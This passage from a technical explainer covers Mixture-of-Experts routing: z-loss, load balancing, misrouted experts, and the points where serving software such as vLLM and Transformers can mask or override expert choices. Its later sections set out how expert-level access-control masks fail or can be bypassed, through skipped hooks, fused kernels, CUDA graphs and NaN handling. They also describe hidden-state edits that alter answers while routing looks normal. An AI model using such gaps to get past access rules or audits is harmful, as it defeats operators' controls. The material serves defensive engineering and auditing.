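For the six logits in the example, the z-loss is (ln 15.715)² = 7.6. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the softmax scores unchanged but raise the z-loss to 162.7. Large logits are a problem because 16-bit numbers are spaced further apart at large values. In one of *ST-MoE*'s examples, rounding an expert's logit from 128.5 to 128 makes it equal to ten others and cuts the expert's softmax score from 0.142 to 0.091. *ST-MoE* reports that four of six training runs were stable without the z-loss, while all three runs with it were stable and had slightly better quality. These are few runs, but *OLMoE* also reports fewer spikes and better results with the z-loss, though it reduced training speed by about 2%.

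### Balancing over the global batch

The effect of balancing depends on which tokens the shares $f_i$ cover. Large training runs split each batch among many GPUs, and standard software computed the balancing loss separately on each GPU's portion, called a micro-batch, which may contain only a few texts. If all of them are computer code, the loss still pushes the router to spread them evenly over all the experts, which keeps any expert from taking on more code than the others.

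*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by members of Alibaba's Qwen team, computed the shares over the global batch instead, meaning all the texts that contribute to one parameter update. This only requires the GPUs to exchange one count per expert. *GRIN* (2024) had already used this method but hadn't tested its effect separately.

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes. When a cluster was too small to process the whole batch at once, they accumulated the counts over several rounds, as they did for the largest model. In the table, MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics, both scored in per cent.

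| Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Texts balanced together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 120B | 4 → 512 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 | 8.167 → 8.038 |
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 400B | 4 → 512 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 | 7.347 → 7.198 |
| 15B / 2.54B | 400B | 16 → 512 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 | 5.778 → 5.603 |
| 43B / 6.6B | 120B | 8 → 128 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 5.862 → 5.779 |

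Nearly all of the gain comes from the variety of the texts, not from counting more tokens, which makes the shares less noisy. Computing the shares from a random sample of the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch gave a perplexity of 8.041 in the smallest model, almost as good as with the full global batch.

They also found that timing matters. A run that switched from balancing over 2 texts to 512 after a tenth of the training ended with a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for balancing over 512 texts from the start and 7.383 for never switching. Switching after the first tenth therefore lost nearly half the benefit, which fits other reports that routing settles early.

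Global-batch balancing made the largest model's training steps 5.8% slower, mostly because individual GPUs had uneven work. Adding a very weak micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6%. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists global-batch balancing among that family's training methods, so the method applies to Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Adjusting the selection bias

A strong balancing loss can harm the model, because its gradient competes with that of the language-modelling loss. DeepSeek's selection bias avoids this by keeping balance out of the gradient altogether. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, start every expert's bias at zero and update it after each batch:

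$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert i received, $\bar{c}$ is the average over all experts, and u is 0.001. If the average is 100 tokens, an expert with 140 has its bias lowered by 0.001, and one with 60 has it raised by 0.001. An expert with 99 also gets the full 0.001, since only the sign counts. Making the step proportional to the shortfall balanced the load a little better but didn't improve perplexity.

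In a model with 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 9.50 with the bias and 9.56 with a balancing loss. The busiest expert had 4% more than the average load with the bias and 72% more with the loss. With 3 billion parameters, the perplexities were 7.92 and 7.97. These gains are small, and Qiu and colleagues found that using global rather than micro-batch counts matters more than the choice of method. In their smallest model, updating the bias from micro-batch counts gave a perplexity of 8.521, while global counts gave 8.080, close to the 8.038 of the global balancing loss. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that the bias method hurt performance in models with very many experts.

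Newer methods calculate the bias directly instead of adjusting it in small steps. In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each token's logit for an expert would have to rise for that expert to be selected. They then set the bias so that the expert would receive exactly its fair share of the tokens. They report that Kimi K3 uses an approximate version of this calculation. In the worst layer, the busiest expert's excess load was 74% with their exact version, compared with 92% when they averaged separate estimates from each GPU. They trained only one model size with one random seed.

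### No one tests the other experts

None of these methods tests whether a different set of experts would have predicted the token better. The language-modelling loss depends on the experts that ran, the balancing loss on counts and average scores, and the selection bias on counts alone. The load can also be even when the router chooses experts poorly. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) found that a balancing loss cut load differences from about 10% to below 0.4%, but the router still chose experts almost as if at random.

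Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested routers' choices directly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, OLMoE-1B-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They had each model solve hard competition mathematics problems and kept solutions with correct answers. For each token of a solution, they took the 32 highest-scoring experts in the last layer and drew 32 alternative sets of the normal size from them by adding random noise to the logits. They ran the model with each set and recorded the probability it gave to the solution's next token.

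They sorted the tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the results were:

| Average probability under alternatives | Share of tokens | Normal set was the best of 33 | Probability with normal set | Probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

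For most tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered. For the hardest ones, the best set of experts raised the probability of the right token by 20.4 percentage points. The corresponding increase was 24.9 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 20.8 in OLMoE and 11.8 in GPT-OSS. In Qwen's first and middle layers, it was 11.4 and 12.8 points.

These gaps overstate how much a better router could gain, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best of 33 sets after the fact, knowing the right token. The best of 33 would beat a typical set even if all the differences were luck. The rankings are better evidence. By chance, the router's choice would come first 3.0% of the time (1 in 33) and in the top ten 30.3% of the time. On Qwen's hardest tokens, it came first 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 36.7% of the time. So the router's choice is usually middling on these tokens, and the router's scores are a poor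 guide to which of its 32 highest-scoring experts would work best. The study changes one layer at a time, so it doesn't show whether such errors add up or cancel out across layers.

Yoon and colleagues then tried to improve the choices by retraining only the last layer's router, about 0.001% of the model, on roughly 2,000 correct solutions. Wherever the model had predicted a token poorly, they sampled other sets of experts and, if one did better, adjusted the router to favour it. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on 90 problems from two mathematics competitions, with 160 attempts per problem. The chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts rose slightly for most values of n.

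They call this a minimal existence check, which seems right. They compared the new router only with the original, so some of the gain may come from extra training on correct solutions rather than from comparing sets of experts. When they ran the new Qwen router on the original solutions, the probability of the right token in the hardest group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, although the normal set ranked first slightly more often.

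Training could include some of the missing comparison. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes DenseMixer, a method that uses the outputs of all the experts to calculate the router's gradient but leaves routing unchanged when the model is in use. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that would mean running 128 experts per layer during training instead of 8, which would lose most of the computational savings of sparse routing.

### Nothing ties an expert to a permission

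These calculations use the text, the experts' outputs and the load. They include no term for a topic, a user or a permission, which matters to anyone who wants to enforce an access policy through routing. An expert may come to handle a lot of chemistry because that lowers the loss, but nothing requires it to handle all the chemistry, or only chemistry.

Balancing also makes it harder for the router to reserve an expert for a rare subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert's fair share is 8/128, or 6.25%, of all tokens. If a sensitive subject makes up 0.1% of the training text, an expert that ran only for that subject would receive less than one sixtieth of its fair share. A balancing loss would push the router to send that expert other tokens too, and a selection bias would keep rising until the expert received them. Global-batch balancing leaves more room for specialisation, but only for subjects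 common enough to supply roughly an expert's fair share of tokens.

Developers can build in a stronger connection by changing the training. *EMO* (2026) restricts each document to a subset of the experts, so its tokens have to share them. Micro-batch balancing made this training unstable because it pushed the same tokens towards all the experts, so the developers had to balance globally instead. The restriction applies to documents, not permissions. To tie an expert to a permission, a developer would have to decide which text may train that expert and which requests may run it.

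## At which points can the routing decision be changed?

Training doesn't tie experts to permissions, so anyone who wants a rule about which experts run has to apply it while the model is in use. Software can intervene at six points: the hidden state that the router reads, the logits, the set of experts eligible for top-k, the list of chosen experts, their gate weights, and the experts' outputs. Changes at the last two points normally affect how much an expert contributes, not whether it runs.

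The table applies all of these changes except hidden-state edits to the six-expert example, where the router keeps two experts and renormalises. As before, x is (1, 1), and experts 1, 2 and 3 output (2, −1), (0, 4) and (10, 0).

| Change | Experts that run | Gate weights | Hidden state passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 0.622, 0.378 | (2.245, 1.888) |
| Add 2 to expert 3's logit | 3 and 1 | 0.622, 0.378 | (7.980, 0.622) |
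| Add 2 to expert 3 for selection only | 3 and 1 | 0.182, 0.818 | (4.459, 0.182) |
| Mask expert 1 before top-k | 2 and 3 | 0.731, 0.269 | (3.689, 3.924) |
| Put expert 3 in expert 1's place on the list, keep the weights | 3 and 2 | 0.622, 0.378 | (7.225, 2.510) |
| Set expert 1's gate weight to 0 | 1 and 2 | 0, 0.378 | (1.000, 2.510) |
| Set expert 1's output to 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.622, 0.378 | (1.000, 2.510) |

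### Editing the hidden state

Researchers often control a language model by adding a fixed vector u to its hidden state h. They might compute u from the difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers. In a Mixture-of-Experts model, adding u also changes the router's logits by Wu, because the router and the experts take the same h as input. If this raises expert 3's logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the router selects experts 3 and 1, as in the table's second row. The experts' outputs also change, because they now process h + u.

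Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, confine the edit to directions that the router doesn't read. They remove the part of u that would change any logit and add only the rest:

$$h' = h + (I - QQ^\top)\,u, \qquad W(h' - h) = 0$$

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of the router's matrix W. For example, if W has a single row, (1, 1), then u = (3, 1) raises the logit by 4. The part of u along this row is (2, 2). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1), which changes the logit by 1 − 1 = 0.

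Large models have many dimensions available for such edits. Qwen3-30B-A3B's router has 128 rows, so its logits depend on at most 128 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions, and at least 1,920 don't affect them. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at least 1,984 dimensions don't affect the router's logits. The hidden state in the six-expert example has only two entries, and almost any matrix with six rows would use both.

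The projection protects only the router in the edited layer. The edited hidden state then passes through experts and attention, and later routers receive something different from what they would have read otherwise. RARE therefore runs the model once without edits and stores the router's input, $h^0$, at selected layers. During the edited run, it corrects the input at those layers to

$$\tilde{h} = h^0 + (I - QQ^\top)(h' - h^0)$$

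This restores the original logits but keeps the part of the change that doesn't affect them. The method needs a second pass over the same tokens. Zhang and colleagues edited 30 of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B and protected 37. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they edited 16 of the 27 and protected 18.

Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between Mixtral's logits in the edited and unedited runs, which is zero when they point in the same direction. Across the last 16 layers, unprotected edits gave distances of 0.038 to 0.119. With both steps of RARE, the distance was below 0.00001 in 12 of those layers and at most 0.004 in the others. But they don't report how often the selected experts stayed the same, and even a tiny change in the logits can swap two experts at the selection boundary.

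Averaged over six models, the edits raised the share of questions for which the model preferred the truthful answer from 41.0% to 58.6%, compared with 42.2% for an older editing method, RepE. Much of that gain probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues built the edits. They tried five ways of building them with the same projection, and the averages ranged from 43.8%, only 1.6 points above RepE, to 58.6%.

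Another test used edits meant to make the models rank a false version of a fact above the true one. The models did so in 96.3% of cases after the edit, up from 16.8%. However, the edits also affected neighbouring facts, and the share of these that stayed correct fell from 85.0% to 22.9%.

For access control, this means someone who can edit hidden states can change a model's answers while its routing looks normal. But an edit can't bypass a mask at the same layer, because the mask applies after the router computes its logits.

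### Adding to the logits

Changing a logit affects only which experts run and with what weights, not the experts' input. Adding 2 to expert 3's logit raises it from 0.5 to 2.5, the highest in the layer. This also multiplies the ratio of expert 3's weight to that of any other selected expert by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Expert 3 then gets a weight of 0.622 and expert 1 gets 0.378.

If the same 2 is added only for selection, the layer still picks experts 3 and 1 but computes their weights from the original logits, 0.5 and 2.0, which gives expert 3 a weight of 0.182. DeepSeek-V3 adds its selection bias to sigmoid scores, which lie between 0 and 1, so a bias of 2 would put an expert ahead of every expert without a bias, for every token. With sigmoid scores, expert 3 would need a bias of only about 0.2 to overtake expert 2.

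Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found that the extra weight matters in practice. They added a constant to the logit of one chosen expert in each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without this change, the router's top-ranked expert has a gate weight of about 0.42. Adding 8 to the chosen expert's logit raised its weight to about 0.96. The other seven experts still ran but shared only about 4% of the weight.

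One test steered the model towards writing clock times. With a constant of 6, the chosen expert already ranked first in every steered layer, yet raising the constant to 8 increased the probability of a clock-time token from 0.139 to 0.457. The expert's rank hadn't changed, so the likely cause is its larger weight.

The side effects differ in a model that doesn't renormalise. In OLMoE, Athmaram and colleagues found that the same constant raised the sum of the gate weights from about 0.4 to 0.98, so the routed experts together contributed more than twice their usual share. The researchers had to scale the weights back to their original total to isolate the effect of changing experts.

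Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, avoid such large weights by setting an expert's score relative to the others. They first convert the logits to the logarithms of their softmax scores. They then set an expert's score slightly above the highest one (for example, by 0.01) to activate it, or slightly below the lowest to deactivate it. In the example, activating expert 3 gives it a weight of 0.502, only slightly more than expert 1's 0.498.

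An ordinary penalty doesn't guarantee that an expert stays out. Subtracting 1 from expert 1's logit leaves it at 1.0, which is still the second-highest, and the expert runs with a weight of 0.378. Subtracting 2 is enough for this token, but not for one that gives expert 1 a logit of 5. A penalty c excludes expert i only if

$$r_i - c < \text{the } k\text{th-highest logit among the other experts}$$

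and the user's text affects both sides. A user who can try many prompts might therefore find one that brings the expert back. Fayyaz and colleagues' method doesn't have this particular weakness, since a deactivated expert always ranks below the experts they left alone. It remains eligible, however, and will run if there are too few others to fill the k places.

### Masking before top-k

A hard mask gives the excluded experts a score of minus infinity before selection. Masking expert 1 leaves expert 2 with the highest logit, 1.5, and expert 3 with the next, 0.5. Their weights are

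$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{0.5}} = 0.731 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{0.5}} = 0.269$$

If a mask adds minus infinity to an expert's logit, top-k can't select that expert as long as at least k eligible experts have finite scores. This holds for every prompt, because any finite logit plus minus infinity is still minus infinity. Huang and Singh (2026) use such a mask in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* to keep unauthorised requests away from experts they added to a model.

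A finite number works too if it is far outside the range of possible scores. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the *hpu grouped topk router* adds the lowest number the format can hold to the scores of experts outside the chosen groups. For 32-bit numbers this is about −3.4 × 10³⁸, so it differs from the penalties above in size.

Masking an expert can also change the weights of the experts that remain. In a model without renormalisation, those weights depend on whether the mask is applied before or after softmax. If software masks expert 1's logit before softmax, the other experts' scores rise so that they still sum to 1, and experts 2 and 3 get weights of 0.538 and 0.198. If it masks expert 1's score after softmax, they keep their original weights of 0.285 and 0.105. The same two experts run in both cases, but their combined output is 1.9 times as large in the first. DeepSeek-V2-Lite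 does not renormalise, so an operator would have to choose between the two methods. Qwen3-30B-A3B does, so both methods give the same weights.

### How a mask can fail

Top-k always returns k experts, so if a mask leaves fewer than k eligible, masked experts fill the remaining places. If software masks every expert in the example except expert 1, top-k returns expert 1 and one of the masked experts. With softmax, the masked expert's weight is $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so it adds nothing to the output, but the layer will normally still run it because top-k selected it.

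The consequences are worse in a router that computes its weights from the original scores, as DeepSeek-V3's does. If expert 2 fills the empty place, it keeps its sigmoid score of 0.818, against 0.881 for expert 1, and supplies 48% of the routed weight despite the mask. To prevent this, software has to check that each layer keeps at least k eligible experts. A mask can therefore exclude at most 120 of the 128 experts in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer and at most 58 of the 64 routed experts in a DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer.

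Group selection makes the check harder. If a policy mask applies only after DeepSeek-V3's router has chosen its four groups, those groups may contain fewer than eight permitted experts even though the layer as a whole has plenty. Applying the mask before group selection avoids some of these cases, but the software still has to count the permitted experts in the selected groups.

A mask that excludes every expert causes a different problem. Programs usually compute softmax by first subtracting the highest logit from all of them. When every logit is minus infinity, that subtraction is undefined, and every expert's score becomes NaN ("not a number"). Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so code that finds the largest score by comparing scores one by one can end up selecting the first expert.

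This happened in vLLM, although the cause was not a mask. *fix* (jhaotingc, 2026) describes how rows that vLLM added to fill a batch produced NaN scores, and the selection code chose expert 0 for all eight places. The duplicates triggered a memory error in other code, and three of eight simultaneous requests to a Qwen3.5 model crashed. The repair, merged in April 2026, replaces NaN with zero, so the code picks experts 0 to 7.

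That is a sensible way to prevent crashes, but it is unsafe for an access policy because, if a fully masked row reached this code, it would select eight experts that the policy had just excluded. llama.cpp, another program for running models, has a similar safeguard. According to a comment in Hex's *topk moe*, a copy of llama.cpp's code, NaN would cause the same expert to be selected repeatedly, so the code substitutes the most negative finite number. Software that enforces a policy should stop the request instead of letting either program choose experts anyway.

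A third mistake is setting masked experts' scores to zero, which is safe with softmax scores but not with logits, which can be negative. Suppose software sets the logits of experts 1, 2 and 3 to zero, and the eligible experts have logits of 0.2, −0.5 and −1.0. Expert 4 ranks first, but a masked expert ranks second and gets a weight of 0.450.

The GitCode implementation's problem with sigmoid scores and negative selection biases also appears in other published code. Hugging Face's *modeling deepseek* adds the bias to the scores and then sets the scores of experts outside the chosen groups to 0.0. EasyDeL does the same in its version of DeepSeek-V3, and also uses the biased scores as gate weights. The fault appears only when fewer than k eligible experts have positive biased scores, which should be rare when the router picks eight experts from 128. These programs use the mask to limit each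 token to certain groups, so an error would let someone past an access rule only if a developer copied the code for a policy mask.

### Replacing the chosen experts

After top-k, the layer has a list of expert numbers and a weight for each. Software can overwrite the expert numbers directly. If it replaces expert 1 with expert 3 and recomputes the weights from the logits, the result is the same as masking expert 1. If it leaves the weights unchanged, expert 3 gets expert 1's weight of 0.622 instead of the 0.269 it would get from the router's logits.

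The ordinary implementation doesn't run experts that aren't on the final list, so filtering that list can give the same guarantee as a mask. Filtering also works in hash-routed layers, where changing the logits doesn't. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the DeepSeek-V4 router uses one replaceable function for both top-k selection and table lookup, according to a code change shown on SemanticDiff.

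The new list must not contain the same expert twice, because fast routines may rely on each token's experts being different. VeOmni's *Fused MoE Kernel Notes* describes a failure caused by repeated experts in DeepSeek-V4's table. If expert 0 fills both places for all 128 tokens, it has 256 rows to process. A routine built for at most one row per token computes the first 128 and can leave arbitrary values in the rest.

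### Changing a weight or an output

Setting expert 1's gate weight to zero after selection leaves expert 2 as the only contributor. No other expert replaces expert 1, as one would with a mask. If the change comes after renormalisation, expert 2 keeps its weight of 0.378 and the layer passes on (1, 2.510). If it comes before, expert 2's weight becomes 1 and the layer passes on (1, 5). Athmaram and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to fix an expert's weight at 0.42. They set it before renormalisation, which changed it to 0.55.

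An expert typically still runs when its gate weight is set to zero. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* describes several ways to run a layer's experts, all of which process the token with the selected experts and use the gate weights to combine the results. vLLM's *cpu fused moe* likewise multiplies the outputs by the weights at the end. Unless the code checks for zeros and skips those experts, it computes the excluded expert's output in full and then multiplies it by zero. A numerical error in that expert can still spoil the result, because zero times infinity or NaN is NaN.

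A zero weight in a log can also be misleading when the experts are split across several GPUs. SemanticDiff's *Fix wrong gradients for all non-expert parameters in expert-parallel training* explains that each GPU in that Transformers setup zeroes the scores of experts stored elsewhere, while the GPU that stores an expert still uses that expert's real score. An auditor who saw only one GPU's weights might wrongly conclude that an expert stored on another GPU had played no part.

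Software can instead let an expert run and then replace its output with zeros. In the example, this gives the same hidden state as zeroing the weight after renormalisation. This is useful for measuring what an expert contributes, but it doesn't prevent the expert's parameters from processing the token.

Some programs run experts that the router didn't select. LLM Compressor's *llmcompressor.modeling.qwen3_moe* has a version of the Qwen3 layer that sends every token to every expert during calibration, when the software measures typical values before compressing a model. Even a correct mask wouldn't keep an expert from running there. To confirm that an expert didn't run, an operator has to check the code that runs the experts as well as the router's list.

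## How do serving systems record and override routing?

Real programs merge some of the steps in the six-expert example, and a policy can intervene only between steps that the code keeps separate. Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM divide the steps differently, and vLLM uses yet another division when it runs a compressed model.

### Transformers: the router returns finished choices

Researchers usually modify a model in the Transformers library with hooks. A hook is a function that PyTorch, the library underlying Transformers, calls before or after a module runs, and it can replace the module's input or output. The obvious way to mask an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would be to put a hook on the router and set that expert's logit to minus infinity in the router's output.

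This has no effect in the current code. In Qwen team and Hugging Face's *modular qwen3 moe* (2025), the layer uses its router, called the gate, roughly like this:

```
logits, weights, chosen = gate(h)
output = experts(h, chosen, weights)      # the logits go unused
```

The gate selects the top-k experts itself, and the layer ignores the logits the gate returns. Editing those logits in a hook on the gate's output therefore doesn't mask any experts. vLLM, which can run models written for Transformers, is also designed for gates that return weights and expert indices.

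A developer can replace the gate's code to apply the mask before top-k. Alternatively, because the gate outputs a score for every expert, a hook can mask those scores, run top-k again and return the new experts and weights. The hook first has to check whether the gate has already applied softmax to the scores.

Hooks can also fail without raising an error. Hugging Face warns that calling a model's forward function directly, instead of calling the model itself, skips the steps that normally run before and after that function. In PyTorch, those steps include hooks, so a policy that relies on one would stop working.

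The code that runs the experts is an even less reliable place to enforce a policy. Hugging Face lists six interchangeable versions of it, and a program can switch between them while the model is loaded. On a GPU, the library automatically switches from the grouped_mm version to batched_mm after processing the prompt, so a filter added only to grouped_mm would apply to the prompt but not to the answer. A mask inside the gate would work with all six versions, because they all use the gate's choice of experts.

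Reading the router is easier than changing it. The setting `output_router_logits` makes the model return every expert's score, although Hugging Face advises against using it outside training. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, so it returns 6,144 scores per token, or about 12 kilobytes at two bytes per score.

### vLLM: the router object and its settings

vLLM builds each Mixture-of-Experts layer from a router, an object that stores the experts' weights, and a runner that carries out the whole calculation. vLLM's *fused moe router* describes the router's main function, select_experts. It takes hidden states and logits and returns gate weights and expert numbers. Nothing in its input identifies the user or the request.

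In vLLM, a developer who builds the layer can supply a custom routing function, which replaces the standard selection, or a complete router object. Either could apply a mask before top-k. vLLM also accepts a selection bias, which it calls a "score correction bias". A very negative value would prevent an expert from being selected, but the same values apply to every ordinary text token from every user.

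vLLM also supports DeepSeek's separate bias for image tokens, which it recognises by reserved token IDs. These IDs can't tell users apart, because two users who type the same word produce the same ID.

The expert map records where each expert is stored when the experts are split across GPUs. It doesn't restrict which experts can be used, since an expert missing from one GPU's map is still available on another. vLLM can also keep extra copies of busy experts to spread the load, so a rule that blocks an expert must block every copy.

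Another source of error is that vLLM passes the routing settings to both the router and the object that stores the weights. According to a comment in the code, one of these settings must match in both places because some routines for compressed weights read the weight object's copy. If a developer supplies a router with a built-in mask, that copy can still describe the unmasked selection.

### Fused kernels can bypass the router object

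In vLLM's ordinary path, Python code calls select_experts and then starts the kernels (GPU programs) that run the chosen experts. A fused kernel saves time by routing the tokens and running the experts in a single GPU call, but the Python code in select_experts may then never run. According to a comment in vLLM's source code, the program shouldn't need to create a router object for such a kernel. It still creates one, so a mask added to that object could look active but have no effect.

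vLLM can take a different path depending on how the experts' weights are stored. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* gives two examples: 16-bit weights for the ordinary path, and 8-bit weights with FlashInfer's routines for the fused one. If an operator tests a mask on the 16-bit model and then switches to an 8-bit copy to save memory, the mask might stop working. To work on both paths, the mask has to change the numbers the kernel receives, such as the logits, or be part of the kernel itself. The operator also has to test how each kernel handles minus infinity.

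### Compiled graphs freeze a hook's decisions

Generating a single token takes many GPU kernels, and starting each one from Python takes time. Serving programs avoid much of this delay with CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that lets a program record a sequence of GPU operations once, including the memory addresses they use, and replay it for later tokens. Python code inside the recorded part runs only during the recording.

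Suppose a hook masks expert 3 if a request is unauthorised, and the program records its graph with an authorised test request. The hook adds no masking operation during recording, so every later request that uses the graph can reach expert 3. If the test request had been unauthorised, the graph would block expert 3 for all of these requests.

vLLM's developers had a related problem when they built a tool to record which experts run. Their first version used callbacks, which are similar to hooks. The graph kept the memory addresses from the time of recording, so later replays gave stale data. The developers now reserve a permanent GPU buffer at the start and attach a part of it to each layer.

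A mask could use the same design in reverse. The software would write new mask values into a fixed buffer before each step, and the graph would always add the buffer's contents to the logits. GPUs that share a layer also need matching graphs, because otherwise they can wait for each other forever. Every GPU's graph therefore has to include the masking operation, even when no user in the batch is restricted.

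### What vLLM's routing record contains

With the option enable-return-routed-experts, vLLM returns the selected experts along with the text. There is one array for the prompt and one for the answer, each with the shape

$$\text{tokens} \times \text{MoE layers} \times k$$

Each entry is an expert number stored in two bytes. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs 48 × 8 × 2 = 768 bytes per token, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs 26 × 6 × 2 = 312. A 20-token question with a 200-token answer takes 169 kilobytes for the first model and 69 for the second. A service that processes a billion tokens a day with Qwen3-30B-A3B would produce 768 gigabytes of records a day before compression.

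In vLLM's test with 1,024 random input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, recording the routing reduced throughput by about 2%. Most of the slowdown comes from copying the expert IDs into the GPU buffer at each layer. The transfer to ordinary memory happens while the GPU works on the next step. Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, stayed the same.

The record leaves out logits and gate weights, so it can show that the router selected expert 17, but not whether that expert supplied 2% or 60% of the routed weight, or how narrowly it made the top k.

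Another version of vLLM's recorder stores each expert number in one byte if the model has at most 256 experts. That halves the storage for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 384 bytes per token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs 162 bytes instead of 156, because this version also reserves space for the first layer, which has no routed experts.

### Training needs the record because two programs route differently

vLLM offers this record mainly for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model answers problems, a grader scores the answers, and the training program makes the tokens of good answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast serving program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and calculate the updates with a different one, such as Megatron. Both programs have the same weights, but rounding differences can swap experts near the selection boundary.

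Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differs between inference and training software. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron. About 10% of router decisions gave a different set of experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If the disagreements were spread at random over the 48 layers, they would affect more than 99% of tokens, so they must cluster on some tokens.

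This matters because common training methods weight each token by a ratio of probabilities:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ under the model that wrote the answer, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)$ is its probability under the model in training. The ratio is meant to measure how much training has changed the model. If the two probabilities are computed with different experts, the ratio also includes that difference, and part of each update responds to noise.

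Ma and colleagues' remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, makes the training program run the experts that the serving program recorded. The training program still calculates their gate weights from its own logits, so the router can still learn. Suppose the record for the six-expert example lists experts 1 and 3, while the training program's logits are highest for experts 1 and 2. Replay runs experts 1 and 3 anyway, with weights of 0.818 and 0.182.

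The table shows the effect on four models. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match.

| Model | Tokens per million whose probabilities differ more than twofold | KL divergence × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 254 → 5.8 | 1.37 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 2,250 → 216 | 4.06 → 1.17 |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 98 → 1.1 | 1.03 → 0.50 |
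| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 17 → 0.7 | 0.37 → 0.19 |

The dense model Qwen3-8B had a value of 0.64 in a similar test, so replay removes most of the extra mismatch that routing causes in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The remaining mismatch comes from ordinary numerical differences, which dense models have too.

Replay also made training more stable. Ma and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, a widely used method that applies the ratio to each token. Without replay, the run collapsed at step 60, and its best average on four mathematics benchmarks was 62.2%. With replay, training lasted the full 180 steps and reached 71.8%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite collapsed at step 100 without replay, with a best score of 23.6%, while the run with replay was stable for 250 steps and reached 26.4%. The scores somewhat favour replay because the researchers reported each run's best checkpoint on the test problems, and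 longer runs had more checkpoints to choose from. Replay increased the time per token by 3.45%.

Freezing the router's weights instead didn't prevent a collapse, which came at about step 120. This is unsurprising because a frozen router still receives slightly different hidden states in the two programs.

### Replay is common but not always necessary

Routing also changes when training updates the model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base replaced roughly 10% of the experts that ran for the same answer. They had earlier handled this by replaying the old model's expert choices. GRPO needed this replay to train properly, but storing and sending the choices took memory and bandwidth, and they thought replay could limit what the model learned.

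Their new method, GSPO, compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. Its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so if one token's probability doubles in a 10,000-token answer, the ratio changes by only 0.007%. They report stable training without replay and used the method for later Qwen3 models.

Ma and colleagues found that GSPO without replay was stable on one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B but collapsed at step 90 on another, where GRPO with replay kept going. On the first version, adding replay to GSPO raised its best average from 66.8% to 69.0%.

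*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that replaying the training program's own earlier routing choices corrects only for changes in the model. Replaying the serving program's choices also corrects for differences between the two programs, so the serving program has to record its choices.

Developers don't agree on how necessary replay is. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to Mixture-of-Experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. The training system described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) enables it in several standard configurations but not in the reference run for GLM-5.2. *What Broke & Why* reports one ordinary GRPO run that collapsed at step 10 and a later one on the same model that stayed healthy for all 50 steps. Recorded choices can also become outdated as the router learns, which *PR2* (2026) tries to solve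 by predicting how the router will change.

A layer can run the experts on a list supplied from outside, which is useful for access control, but this happens in the training program. Ma and colleagues discuss making a serving program accept such a list when it reprocesses earlier text, and describe the implementation as complex.

### Why a training log is not yet an audit log

A training program can discard an answer if its routing record is missing. An auditor can't ignore the gap, because the missing request may be the one that broke the rule. vLLM's record has several gaps of this kind:

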